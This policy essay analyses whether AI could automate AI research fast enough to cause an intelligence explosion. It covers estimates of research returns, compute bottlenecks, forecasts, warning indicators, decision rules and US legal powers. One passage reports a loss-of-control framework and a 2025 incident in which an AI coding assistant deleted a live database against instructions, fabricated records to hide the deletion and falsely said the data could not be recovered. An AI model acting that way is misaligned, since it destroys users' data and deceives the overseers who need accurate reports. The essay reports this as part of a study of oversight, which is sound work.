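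If r stays above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With r at 2, they would all be over in about 15 months, and with r at 1.2, in about 41. These figures are not forecasts. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence, hardware speed is limited, and r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Economists have also tested such models mainly on growth rates of a few percent a year. The model can show whether progress would speed up at first and roughly how sharply, but not where the speed-up would stop.

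### What the estimates imply

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible, and they want governments to prepare for it now. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Two others, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had published a study of r in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation. Alan Chan, the first author, also led the proposal for 14 metrics of research automation.

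One estimate begins with the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The range is 2 million to 200 million if the tokens per researcher could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation assumes that a system as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that the company would use all of its computing power for research and none for customers.

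For r, Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are wide (0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2), and only one excludes values below 1.

The historical figures might be too high, because training compute grew rapidly over the same years and may have caused some of the gains attributed to software. The transformer, for example, the design behind current language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. The figures might also be too low, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools for agents. Using the number of authors to measure research labour could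 bias the figures either way. If a subfield also benefits from discoveries in neighbouring fields, the count leaves out some of the labour behind its progress.

The estimate of a takeoff's length includes a parameter, λ (lambda), for how much the pace of discovery rises when more researchers work at the same time. Each doubling then takes 2^(λ × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, which reduces to the simpler formula when λ is 1. The averages for the three subfields imply a λ of 1.40 and an r of about 1.39, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

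A λ of 1.40 is hard to accept because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast. The same paper lists duplicated effort among the reasons to expect the pace to less than double. If r is unchanged, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and about 32 months with λ at 0.7. Progress still accelerates in both cases, because acceleration depends only on r.

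On the other hand, the calculation may underestimate early progress because it starts from today's rate. If full automation suddenly added millions of researchers, the first doubling could take much less than 4.5 months. How much less depends on how useful the extra researchers would be without extra chips.

Forethought's 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues, without relying on an estimate of r, that progress could be very fast. It extrapolates two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. Once AI research effort equalled human effort, total research effort would grow many times over each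 year instead of slowly. The paper concludes that this would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

The tenfold fall in cost is the weak point in the argument. It comes from years when people made most of the discoveries and companies were adding chips quickly, so it is poor evidence of how long efficiency would keep improving after automation. The argument also covers technology as a whole. The paper predicts slower gains in fields such as drug development that depend on slow or expensive experiments, so AI research could speed up well before the rest of science.

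### Experiments and chips

The most disputed constraint is the computing power that experiments need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether compute and research labour are "gross complements", which roughly means that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If they are, a company whose chips can run 100 large experiments a month could still run only 100 with a thousand times as many researchers. The researchers could choose the experiments more carefully, but further thought would eventually add little. If compute and labour are good substitutes, the researchers could learn nearly as much from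 many small experiments or from theory, and progress would keep accelerating.

The available data do not settle the question, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings of Whitfill and Wu inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest there will be no software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. More efficient algorithms alone would not remove that limit, because they make the compute for experiments and for frontier runs go further by the same factor. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. But a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a company may not find out until it has paid for the large run.

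Some discoveries may also need bigger training runs before they improve capability. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Beyond that point, AI researchers could keep finding better methods, but capability would not rise until someone built more chips for larger training runs.

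### Time, tasks and data

A training run can take three months or more. In the table, with r at 2, the fifth doubling takes only five weeks, so a company that had to train a new model from scratch for each doubling could not match that pace. It could shorten its runs as training became more efficient, or keep improving an existing model with further training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either approach could help. If they helped only a little, a takeoff would probably come in large steps several months apart.

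Work that AI cannot do may also limit progress. If research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, speeding up half of it can at most double its output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead uses a model in which extra work on one task partly makes up for less work on another, and people move to the tasks that AI cannot perform. With the degree of substitution the paper assumes, automating half of the tasks could raise output up to sixfold if AI labour were unlimited. Automating 90 percent could raise it more than 300-fold, compared with tenfold under fixed proportions. AI never automates everything in this model, but an intelligence explosion is still possible if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

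These ceilings depend heavily on the assumed degree of substitution, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. If the last tasks left to people include deciding what to work on, much more coding may not make up for slow or poor decisions.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development far more than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that do not last. Suppose training involves two processes that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold saving on the same process lowers it only to $50.5 million. The company's progress would look like the start of an explosion during the first saving, but would soon stall unless AI also learned to improve the second process. Some methods also have a natural limit. For example, code that already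 uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

A shortage of data could also slow progress. On current trends, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies get around this with reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts. The same approach suits AI research, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result, but in biology, getting a result may require a laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think near-term progress is more likely to accelerate in "narrow" capabilities, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole range of useful work.

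*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that some critics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, think diminishing returns will prevent an explosion altogether. But r already accounts for diminishing returns, so the fact that ideas get harder to find does not refute the model. The critics are right only if r is below 1 or falls below 1 early. Historical estimates suggest that r is not below 1, though they don't rule it out, and they don't show whether it would fall below 1 early.

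### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

The nine authors of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tried to measure how strong the feedback is now. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI is enough to keep speeding up progress when chips, human researchers and other outside inputs stop growing. For that, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which plays the same role as r but counts compute as well as labour among the inputs
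- the proportional gain in research effort from a small rise in AI capability
- the gain in AI capability from a small proportional improvement in algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has raised scores by around 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Each extra point on the index then has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

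The observed gain is about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview, which is what 9 percent per point compounds to over 16 points. Reaching the 15 percent threshold would have required a more than ninefold uplift. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

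The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the paper acknowledges, and uplift usually overstates the gain in research output. Both points support the paper's conclusion. The assumed return to research is a bigger problem. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the paper also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold for all parts of model development combined. Using the tenfold estimate in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent per point, which the observed 9 percent would exceed.

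Research inputs may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, but in the meantime it could speed up research without any change in the underlying feedback.

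An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. The Indian Express reported that average uplift doubled within a few months in informal polls at Anthropic. If the model behind that change was less than five points better than its predecessor, the gain per point would be above 15 percent. The poll answers are too unreliable to show that the threshold has been crossed, which is a reason to repeat the measurement.

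Tadepalli models where the feedback would lead if recent trends in AI progress continued. In the model, AI improves research through its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform, and its efficiency, which is how much research it does with a given amount of compute. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how quickly people can do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

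Capability and efficiency improvements each have their own r, and the lower of the two determines whether an explosion occurs. Tadepalli estimates an r of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs across their likely ranges. The more useful finding is that efficiency had the lower r in 80 percent of the simulations. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so a government could learn more about the chance of a fast takeoff from companies' own records of that rate than from almost any other figure they could share.

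The model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute they would need for experiments and training. The 49 percent figure is therefore too high if that compute turns out to be a bottleneck.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic looked at a shorter period. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In a reply for Anthropic, reported by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that progress could by default accelerate further.

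METR's finding is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR. Cunningham and colleagues asked what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, but Anthropic is still buying more chips. As long as outside inputs keep growing, a company can speed up for a year or longer even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. An acceleration factor of 1.9 is therefore not evidence that r is above 1.

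Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to make still better models. This economic feedback is slower than the software feedback, but Cunningham and colleagues show that the two add together, so an acceleration could sustain itself even if the software feedback were too weak to do so alone. The economic feedback is also easier to interrupt. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and a shortage of power or investors would have a similar effect.

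### Forecasts of the pace

Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 considered a fast takeoff unlikely in the near term. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, a measure that combines chips with better algorithms, would grow at three times its earlier rate by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave an 8 percent chance. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is high enough to make those odds look low, although it uses a different measure and covers only one company.

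In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, including Clark, report tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both forecasts are about when automation will arrive, and a forecaster could accept either and still expect progress to slow afterwards because r is below 1.

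The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the best-known scenario of a fast takeoff, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. thezvi calculates that the acceleration METR measured is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Progress ahead of schedule supports the scenario's early stages, but it is much weaker evidence for the later ones, when AI systems would do the research without people and the outcome would depend on untested bottlenecks.

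### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, objects that people conflate two processes. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he defines weak recursion as using a technology as an important input in making better versions of it. Metalsmiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for building more railways. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and build its own successor autonomously, which as far as he knows has never happened.

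Ball accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR found faster improvement on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that the specifying is usually done by human researchers, following goals set by human managers. He also notes that companies have enormously increased the compute they use to run models for their own research. In his view, money limits the process, because a company can use only as much AI labour as it can pay for.

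The distinction matches what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI working mainly as an assistant, and it usefully corrects claims that recursive self-improvement in the strict sense has begun. Ball still thinks weak recursion could raise frontier capabilities faster than ever before over the following year or so and make the best systems considerably more dangerous, in chemistry and cryptography among other fields. He supports embedded outside evaluators, audits and disclosure of incidents, and opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI. His employer would lose a great deal from such a ban, though he says the views are his own.

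Ball's distinction concerns who directs the research, whereas r measures how much each improvement adds to the next, so either can change without the other. A company could hand all of its research to AI and still see progress slow because r is 0.7, which makes each doubling take 35 percent longer than the last. Another company could keep people in charge of every major decision while AI made them so productive that progress kept accelerating. A government that watched only for strong recursion would miss the second company. If it watched only the pace of progress, it could overlook the first, where there might be nobody left who understands the models.

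## How much warning would the signs give?

A trigger is useful only if it gives a government more time than it needs to respond. That time depends mostly on how AI progress continues after the trigger, which nobody can yet predict with confidence. A government therefore has to weigh an early warning that may be false against a more reliable one that may come too late.

### A worked example

Suppose a government sets its trigger at an acceleration factor of 2. It fears a capability, perhaps automated attacks that could disable most power grids, that would take four more years to reach at the earlier rate of progress. If the factor stays at 2, it will take half as long, so the lead time is 24 months.

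Suppose the factor doubles each time AI completes another year's worth of progress. The first year of progress takes six months at a factor of 2, the next takes three months at 4, the next six weeks at 8, and the last about three weeks at 16. The total lead time is only 11.25 months. A response that takes 13 months would finish 11 months early if the factor stays constant, and almost two months late if it keeps doubling.

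For the first six months after the trigger, nobody could tell these two futures apart, because the factor is 2 in both. A government that waited to see whether the factor would rise to 4 would have just over five months left when it did. Progress would also look reassuringly slow for much of the 11.25 months. At the halfway point, AI would have covered less than a quarter of the distance to the feared capability.

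| Distance to the capability, in years of earlier progress | Lead time if the factor stays at 2 | Lead time if the factor keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 11.25 months |
| 8 | 48 months | Just under 12 months |

If the factor keeps doubling, the lead time never reaches 12 months, no matter how far off the capability is, so a response that takes 13 months always comes too late. The last row is the least realistic, because real progress would probably run into some of the bottlenecks that takeoff models are meant to represent. But if acceleration continues for even a few years' worth of progress, a better estimate of how far off the capability is would add little warning.

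Uncertainty about the present rate matters less in this example. METR's range for Anthropic, as reported by Infobae, is 1.3 to 3. If the factor stayed constant, four years of progress would take 37 months at 1.3 and 16 months at 3, so a 13-month response would finish in time in either case.

The government could gain time by setting the trigger a year of progress earlier, when the acceleration factor is still 1. At that pace the extra year of progress takes 12 months, so the lead times become 36 and 23.25 months, and the 13-month response succeeds in both futures. But a factor of 1 is ordinary progress, so the factor can't serve as the sign. The government would need a sign that tends to rise before the pace does, such as test results. Test results can also rise when no fast takeoff follows, so the earlier trigger would also cause more false alarms.

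The other way is to respond faster. The 13 months might consist of four months to notice the trigger, three to decide and six to carry out the decision. Four months to notice is realistic, since Anthropic took about that long to announce that it had met a threshold it may have crossed by mid-July. METR's investigation alone lasted 12 weeks from its first day to publication. Anthropic had begun arranging it earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to a statement by McCandlish in ETV Bharat. An investigation arranged only after a trigger would probably take longer. If companies reported the figure within one month, the response time would fall to ten months, and the original trigger would be early enough in both futures.

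A legal duty to report is the obvious way to help officials notice the signs sooner, but strict rules could backfire by giving company lawyers more say over what officials hear. Some former government officials at the 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally. A reporting law should leave those informal channels open, and whistleblower protection would help if a company chose to say nothing.

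### When a false alarm is worth the risk

How many false alarms a government should tolerate depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that a fast takeoff is coming, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the loss that acting in time would avert, after subtracting the cost of the response itself. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the effort is wasted if no takeoff comes. Waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is the better choice when

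p > C / (C + L)

If L is 20, a response with a C of 1, such as drafting emergency plans, is worthwhile once p exceeds about 5 percent. A response with a C of 10, such as stopping large training runs for several months, is worthwhile only once p exceeds 33 percent.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control over AI a security priority. By this rule, 5 percent is enough whenever the loss averted is at least 19 times the loss from a false alarm. That ratio is plausible for making plans and hiring experts, but much less so for measures that would damage the economy or risk a war.

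The weak point of the rule is L, because anyone can justify a measure by imagining a large enough disaster. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction. They accept that being unprepared could be catastrophic, but point out that the harm from too much precaution is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the research that never happened or the small companies that regulation kept out of the market.

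L should therefore include only the loss that the response would avert, which makes a slow response hard to justify even against a severe danger. If the response has a one-in-four chance of finishing in time, L falls from 20 to 5, and the required probability rises from 5 to 17 percent for the cheap response and from 33 to 67 percent for the expensive one.

A sign can raise or lower the remaining quantity, p. Suppose a government initially sees a 10 percent chance of a fast takeoff, then observes a sign that appears in 80 percent of cases where one is coming and 20 percent of cases where none is. In 1,000 such situations, the sign would appear in 80 of the 100 that lead to a fast takeoff and 180 of the 900 that do not. A fast takeoff follows 80 of the sign's 260 appearances, so seeing it raises the probability from 10 to 31 percent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise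 a probability in light of evidence.

At a probability of 31 percent, the government should carry out the cheap response but not the expensive one. Its starting estimate of 10 percent was already above the 5 percent threshold for the cheap response, so it should have begun that response without waiting for the sign. If the sign had not appeared, the probability would have fallen below 3 percent, and even the cheap response would no longer have been worthwhile.

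Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer for the expensive response:

| Assumptions | Probability of fast takeoff after the sign |
|---|---|
| 10 percent at the start, 80 percent hits, 20 percent false alarms | 31 percent |
| Hits rise to 100 percent | 36 percent |
| False alarms fall to 10 percent | 47 percent |
| Earlier trigger with 90 percent hits and 40 percent false alarms | 20 percent |
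| A second, independent sign of the same quality also appears | 64 percent |
| 8 percent at the start | 26 percent |
| 20 percent at the start | 50 percent |

Halving the false alarms raises the probability more than catching every takeoff does, because most situations in this example do not lead to a takeoff. The earlier trigger still supports cheap preparations, but it weakens the case for an expensive response. A second sign helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, but signs of research automation often aren't independent. One strong new model could raise test scores, staff estimates of uplift and the share of code written by AI at the same time. If the second sign always appears with the first, the probability stays at 31 percent.

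In 2025, superforecasters gave METR an 8 percent chance of much faster AI progress by 2029, and experts gave 20 percent. These starting estimates are a rough stand-in for the odds of a fast takeoff. After the same sign, a government that trusted the superforecasters would be well below the 33 percent bar, while one that trusted the experts would be well above it. Sarma and colleagues cite a forecasting experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters still predicted too little progress. That is a reason to lean towards the experts, though skill at predicting benchmark scores may not extend to predicting a takeoff.

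No one can measure the hit rate of any of these signs, because no fast takeoff has ever happened. The 80 and 20 percent in the example are judgements, but officials can still use the rule to work out how wrong those judgements would have to be to change the decision.

Measurement error adds false alarms, and officials can estimate how often. METR's reading for Anthropic is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If other readings were as uncertain, a company with a true factor of 1.5 would appear to have reached 2 about 4 percent of the time. With five such companies and a separate reading for each every quarter, a government would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm a year. It could require two readings of at least 2 in a row, but the second would take another three months, more than a quarter of the lead time if the factor keeps doubling.

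### Early signs and late signs

A leading indicator changes before the development it tracks, and a trailing indicator changes after it. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. Toner and colleagues class much of the same information, companies' records of how they use AI, as trailing. These descriptions can both be right, because such records come after a company has automated the work but before most of the capability gains that the automation would bring.

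The signs below are listed roughly from earliest to latest. The order builds on the workshop's judgement that tests usually give earlier warning than company records.

| Sign | Why it comes early or late | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of long, loosely specified tasks | AI needs these abilities before it can take over much research | Success in a test may not carry over to real work |
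| Tests of AI research skills | A model can do a task before staff rely on it | Tasks that are easy to grade may be unusually easy to automate |
| Spending and compute plans | Managers commit money before results arrive | Companies may be following a fashion or a rival |
| Size of tasks that staff hand to AI | Staff have already changed how they work | More automation may only keep progress at its old pace |
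| Gap between internal and public models | A company has begun to value a model more for research than for sale | It may be holding the model back for safety reasons |
| Acceleration factor | Analysts need scores from several finished models | Money, hiring or a slow baseline may explain the rise |
| Research staffing | Hiring and layoffs follow changes in the work | A company may simply be cutting costs |
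| Effects outside the company | The new systems are already in use | Other technology may have caused them |

Among the middle rows, the split of computing power between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI deserves more attention than it gets. It would show how far managers trust AI to choose what to study, and almost no tests of research judgement exist. Staffing is a poorer warning sign, since AI could reduce researchers to a minor role before their employer changed whom it hires.

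The workshop participants considered three indicators both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: tests of long tasks, measurements of the pace of AI research, and researchers' own impressions. As a partial substitute for the missing data on ideation and strategy, Toner and colleagues suggest timing how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing them. If the first step took 18 months and the second took nine, officials would have some reason to expect the last one soon. Two intervals are only weak evidence of a trend, but officials would have that evidence before the last step happened.

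How often the signs are checked matters as much as the order in which they appear. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks real-time indicators to give early warning of rapid capability gains, and they consider annual assessments too slow if such gains come in the late 2020s. In the worked example, the 11.25-month lead time could fit entirely between two annual reviews. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring like that used in quantitative finance, where many statistical models process frequent data and analysts adjust the results.

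Much of that data would have to come from inside the companies, including how many experiments AI agents run, how long the experiments last, how often they fail and what kinds of problems staff delegate. Each company has reason to withhold it, because the first to report would expose itself to rivals and regulators. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest common formats for recording the data, which companies could keep private at first and share later if governments agree on a way to coordinate.

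They also match signs to responses. Security measures should be based on what a model can do before its release, while policies for workers can be based on observed changes in jobs and wages. Security agencies therefore have to rely on the signs in the top rows of the table, which give the earliest warnings but also the most false alarms.

### Four paths that start alike

Better data would not necessarily settle whether a takeoff was coming. Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which research automation could unfold:

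- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, and the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. The faster research soon overcomes any bottleneck.
- **Fizzle:** AI again takes over an increasing share, but discoveries become too hard to find for the gains to compound. Capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates some activities but not others, and the ones it cannot do hold back the rest. The name comes from a rule in computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a system.
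- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of work that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central.

In all four paths, AI's share of today's research tasks rises at first, so the share is a poor way to tell an explosion from the alternatives, even if companies measure it perfectly. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. An explosion would almost certainly cross that threshold, but a fizzle might too. If 95 percent of explosions and 70 percent of the other paths crossed it, a crossing would raise the probability of an explosion from 10 percent to only 13 percent. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem that a company may need more automation just to maintain its current pace.

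Combinations of signs are more informative than any single one. Under a fizzle, automation would keep rising while models improved more slowly. Under Amdahl's law, people would keep doing the same few tasks year after year. With an expanding pie, people's tasks would keep changing, which is why the workshop listed the content of researchers' jobs as something to track. A government would have much better grounds for expecting an explosion if it saw faster progress, a growing AI share and fewer kinds of work left for people than if it saw only the growing share.

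Even then, officials could not rule out a bottleneck that had not yet slowed progress. An existing bottleneck would not rule out an explosion either, since automated research might remove it. For these reasons, the workshop's conclusion that an explosion may be hard to detect or exclude in advance is convincing. But it applies less to the immediate danger, because an expanding pie could bring a dangerous cyber capability as quickly as the early stages of an explosion. A government would therefore not need to know which path it was on before strengthening its defences.

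Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people dispute their meaning when a system crosses them. They therefore recommend using triggers to reopen a plan, while leaving officials free to choose what to do.

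Using that freedom takes time, which the worked example counts as part of the response. As a compromise, a government can commit in advance to cheap measures, which are worthwhile under the decision rule even if most alarms are false, and keep its discretion over expensive ones, where a poorly chosen threshold would do more harm.

### Indicators and indications

Intelligence agencies have long dealt with weak and scattered signs. During the Cold War, the United States developed a method called indications and warning to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts list indicators, the things they would expect to see if an attack were coming. They then look for indications, which are evidence that those things are happening. Writing the list early helps stop analysts from later dismissing an unwelcome observation.

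Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the method to loss of control, in which an AI system exceeds its authorised limits so far that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They propose seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Recursive self-improvement is part of the indicator they call model and behaviour drift. Its signs would include unlogged changes to a model and unexpected shifts in its parameters.

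One cited indication is a 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion and falsely told its user that the data could not be recovered.

The framework grades the overall danger on six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 0 there are no indications. At level 1 indications appear only in research settings, at level 2 in isolated incidents in real use, and at level 3 in consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

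The levels are hard to apply. The database incident was isolated, which fits level 2, but it also involved concealment and real damage, which are signs of level 4. It is unclear whether one serious sign is enough or several have to occur together, and the framework's creators take no position on the current level. A government that tied powers to such a scale would have to settle how many signs are enough beforehand, or its agencies would argue about the level when they needed to respond.

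The upper levels also come too late to serve as triggers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that developers may have deployed the systems at scale by level 4, and that AI may act too quickly for people to contain it at critical levels. Levels 2 and 3 are better triggers for beginning a response, even though the evidence there is weaker.

The method would suit research automation well. One indicator might be AI systems starting large experiments without a person's approval, and the matching indication would be a company's access logs showing that they did. Analysts could agree on a dozen such pairs now, including some that would count against a takeoff, such as people moving into new kinds of research work.

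### Why warnings go unheeded

Governments have often had warning of an attack and failed to use it. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) showed that American officials had plenty of evidence of Japanese preparations in 1941, including decoded diplomatic messages. The important signals became obvious only after the attack. Before it, they were mixed with information that was irrelevant or pointed to other targets, which she called noise.

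Washington warned its Pacific commanders on 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The army commander in Hawaii thought sabotage was the main local danger, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard. Japanese pilots destroyed many of them on the ground.

Research automation produces a lot of noise, including product launches, benchmark records and claims meant for investors. A bare warning that "AI is accelerating" could also fail as the Hawaii warning did, with each agency preparing for the danger it already had in mind. A trigger should therefore specify which capability to expect and what each agency should do.

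Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes in famous intelligence failures came most often from the leaders who used the intelligence and seldom from the people who collected it. Leaders fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe, and repeated alarms make them less responsive. In spring 1973, Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack that did not come. When Egypt massed its forces again that autumn, Israel was slower to mobilise, and most of its reservists were still at home when Egypt attacked on 6 October.

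A false alarm also makes the next warning less credible. If a government declared an AI emergency every year on the basis of one uncertain reading, people would soon stop taking its declarations seriously. This is another reason to begin with modest steps, which officials can repeat without losing much credibility.

Cynthia Grabo spent decades as a warning analyst for the US government and wrote the handbook *Anticipating Surprise* in the 1970s. She argued that a warning is a judgement about what is likely, and that it achieves nothing until a policymaker has received and understood it. She did not think that more facts or a majority among analysts would necessarily improve that judgement. METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates her point about majorities, because METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

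thezvi thinks the result should have surprised fewer people, since staff at AI companies had been warning for some time that what they saw internally was alarming. Outsiders had some reason to discount such warnings, given the companies' commercial interests. An independent assessment gets around that problem, but only if the assessors can see the evidence before it is out of date.

Leaders can also understand a warning but reject the advice that comes with it. The Indian Express reports that Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, which other leading AI companies supported. Better measurements might not resolve this kind of disagreement. A president who believed that a slowdown would hand the lead to China would put its cost, C, very high, and could reject it while agreeing with its supporters on the probability of a fast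 takeoff.

Officials can debate C and L before a trigger is reached, so that the debate doesn't use up lead time. They can also rehearse the decision. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe two tabletop exercises on loss of control, which showed how little policymakers knew about its consequences. In the worked example, cutting the decision from three months to one through practice would shorten the response to 11 months, about a week less than the lead time if the factor keeps doubling.

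## When would the signs justify an emergency footing?

A government that accepts a warning about automated research could respond with measures ranging from asking companies for data to taking them over. Some of these measures are so much more disruptive than others that no single trigger could suit them all. The US government also lacks the legal power to take the most drastic ones.

### Seven measures and the law behind them

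Mandatory reporting is the least burdensome measure and the easiest to undo. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defence. In 2023, President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers of very large models to report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a reporting requirement meant to outlast one president would need a statute.

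Government evaluators working inside the companies would see evidence that never reaches a written report. Nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at American power plants, but they also license those plants. No federal agency licenses AI developers, so for now officials can place evaluators only by agreement or as a condition of a government contract.

Securing model weights costs more, because keeping out a foreign intelligence service could mean rebuilding data centres and limiting which employees may handle a model. Agencies can impose security rules on contractors that do classified work, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports of weights, but neither power creates a general security standard for private AI companies.

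The fourth measure, restricted access, forces a company to withhold a model from some users. Export law offers a fast way to do this. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The law clearly covers a model's weights, but customers who send questions to a model never receive its weights, and it is doubtful that answering them counts as an export.

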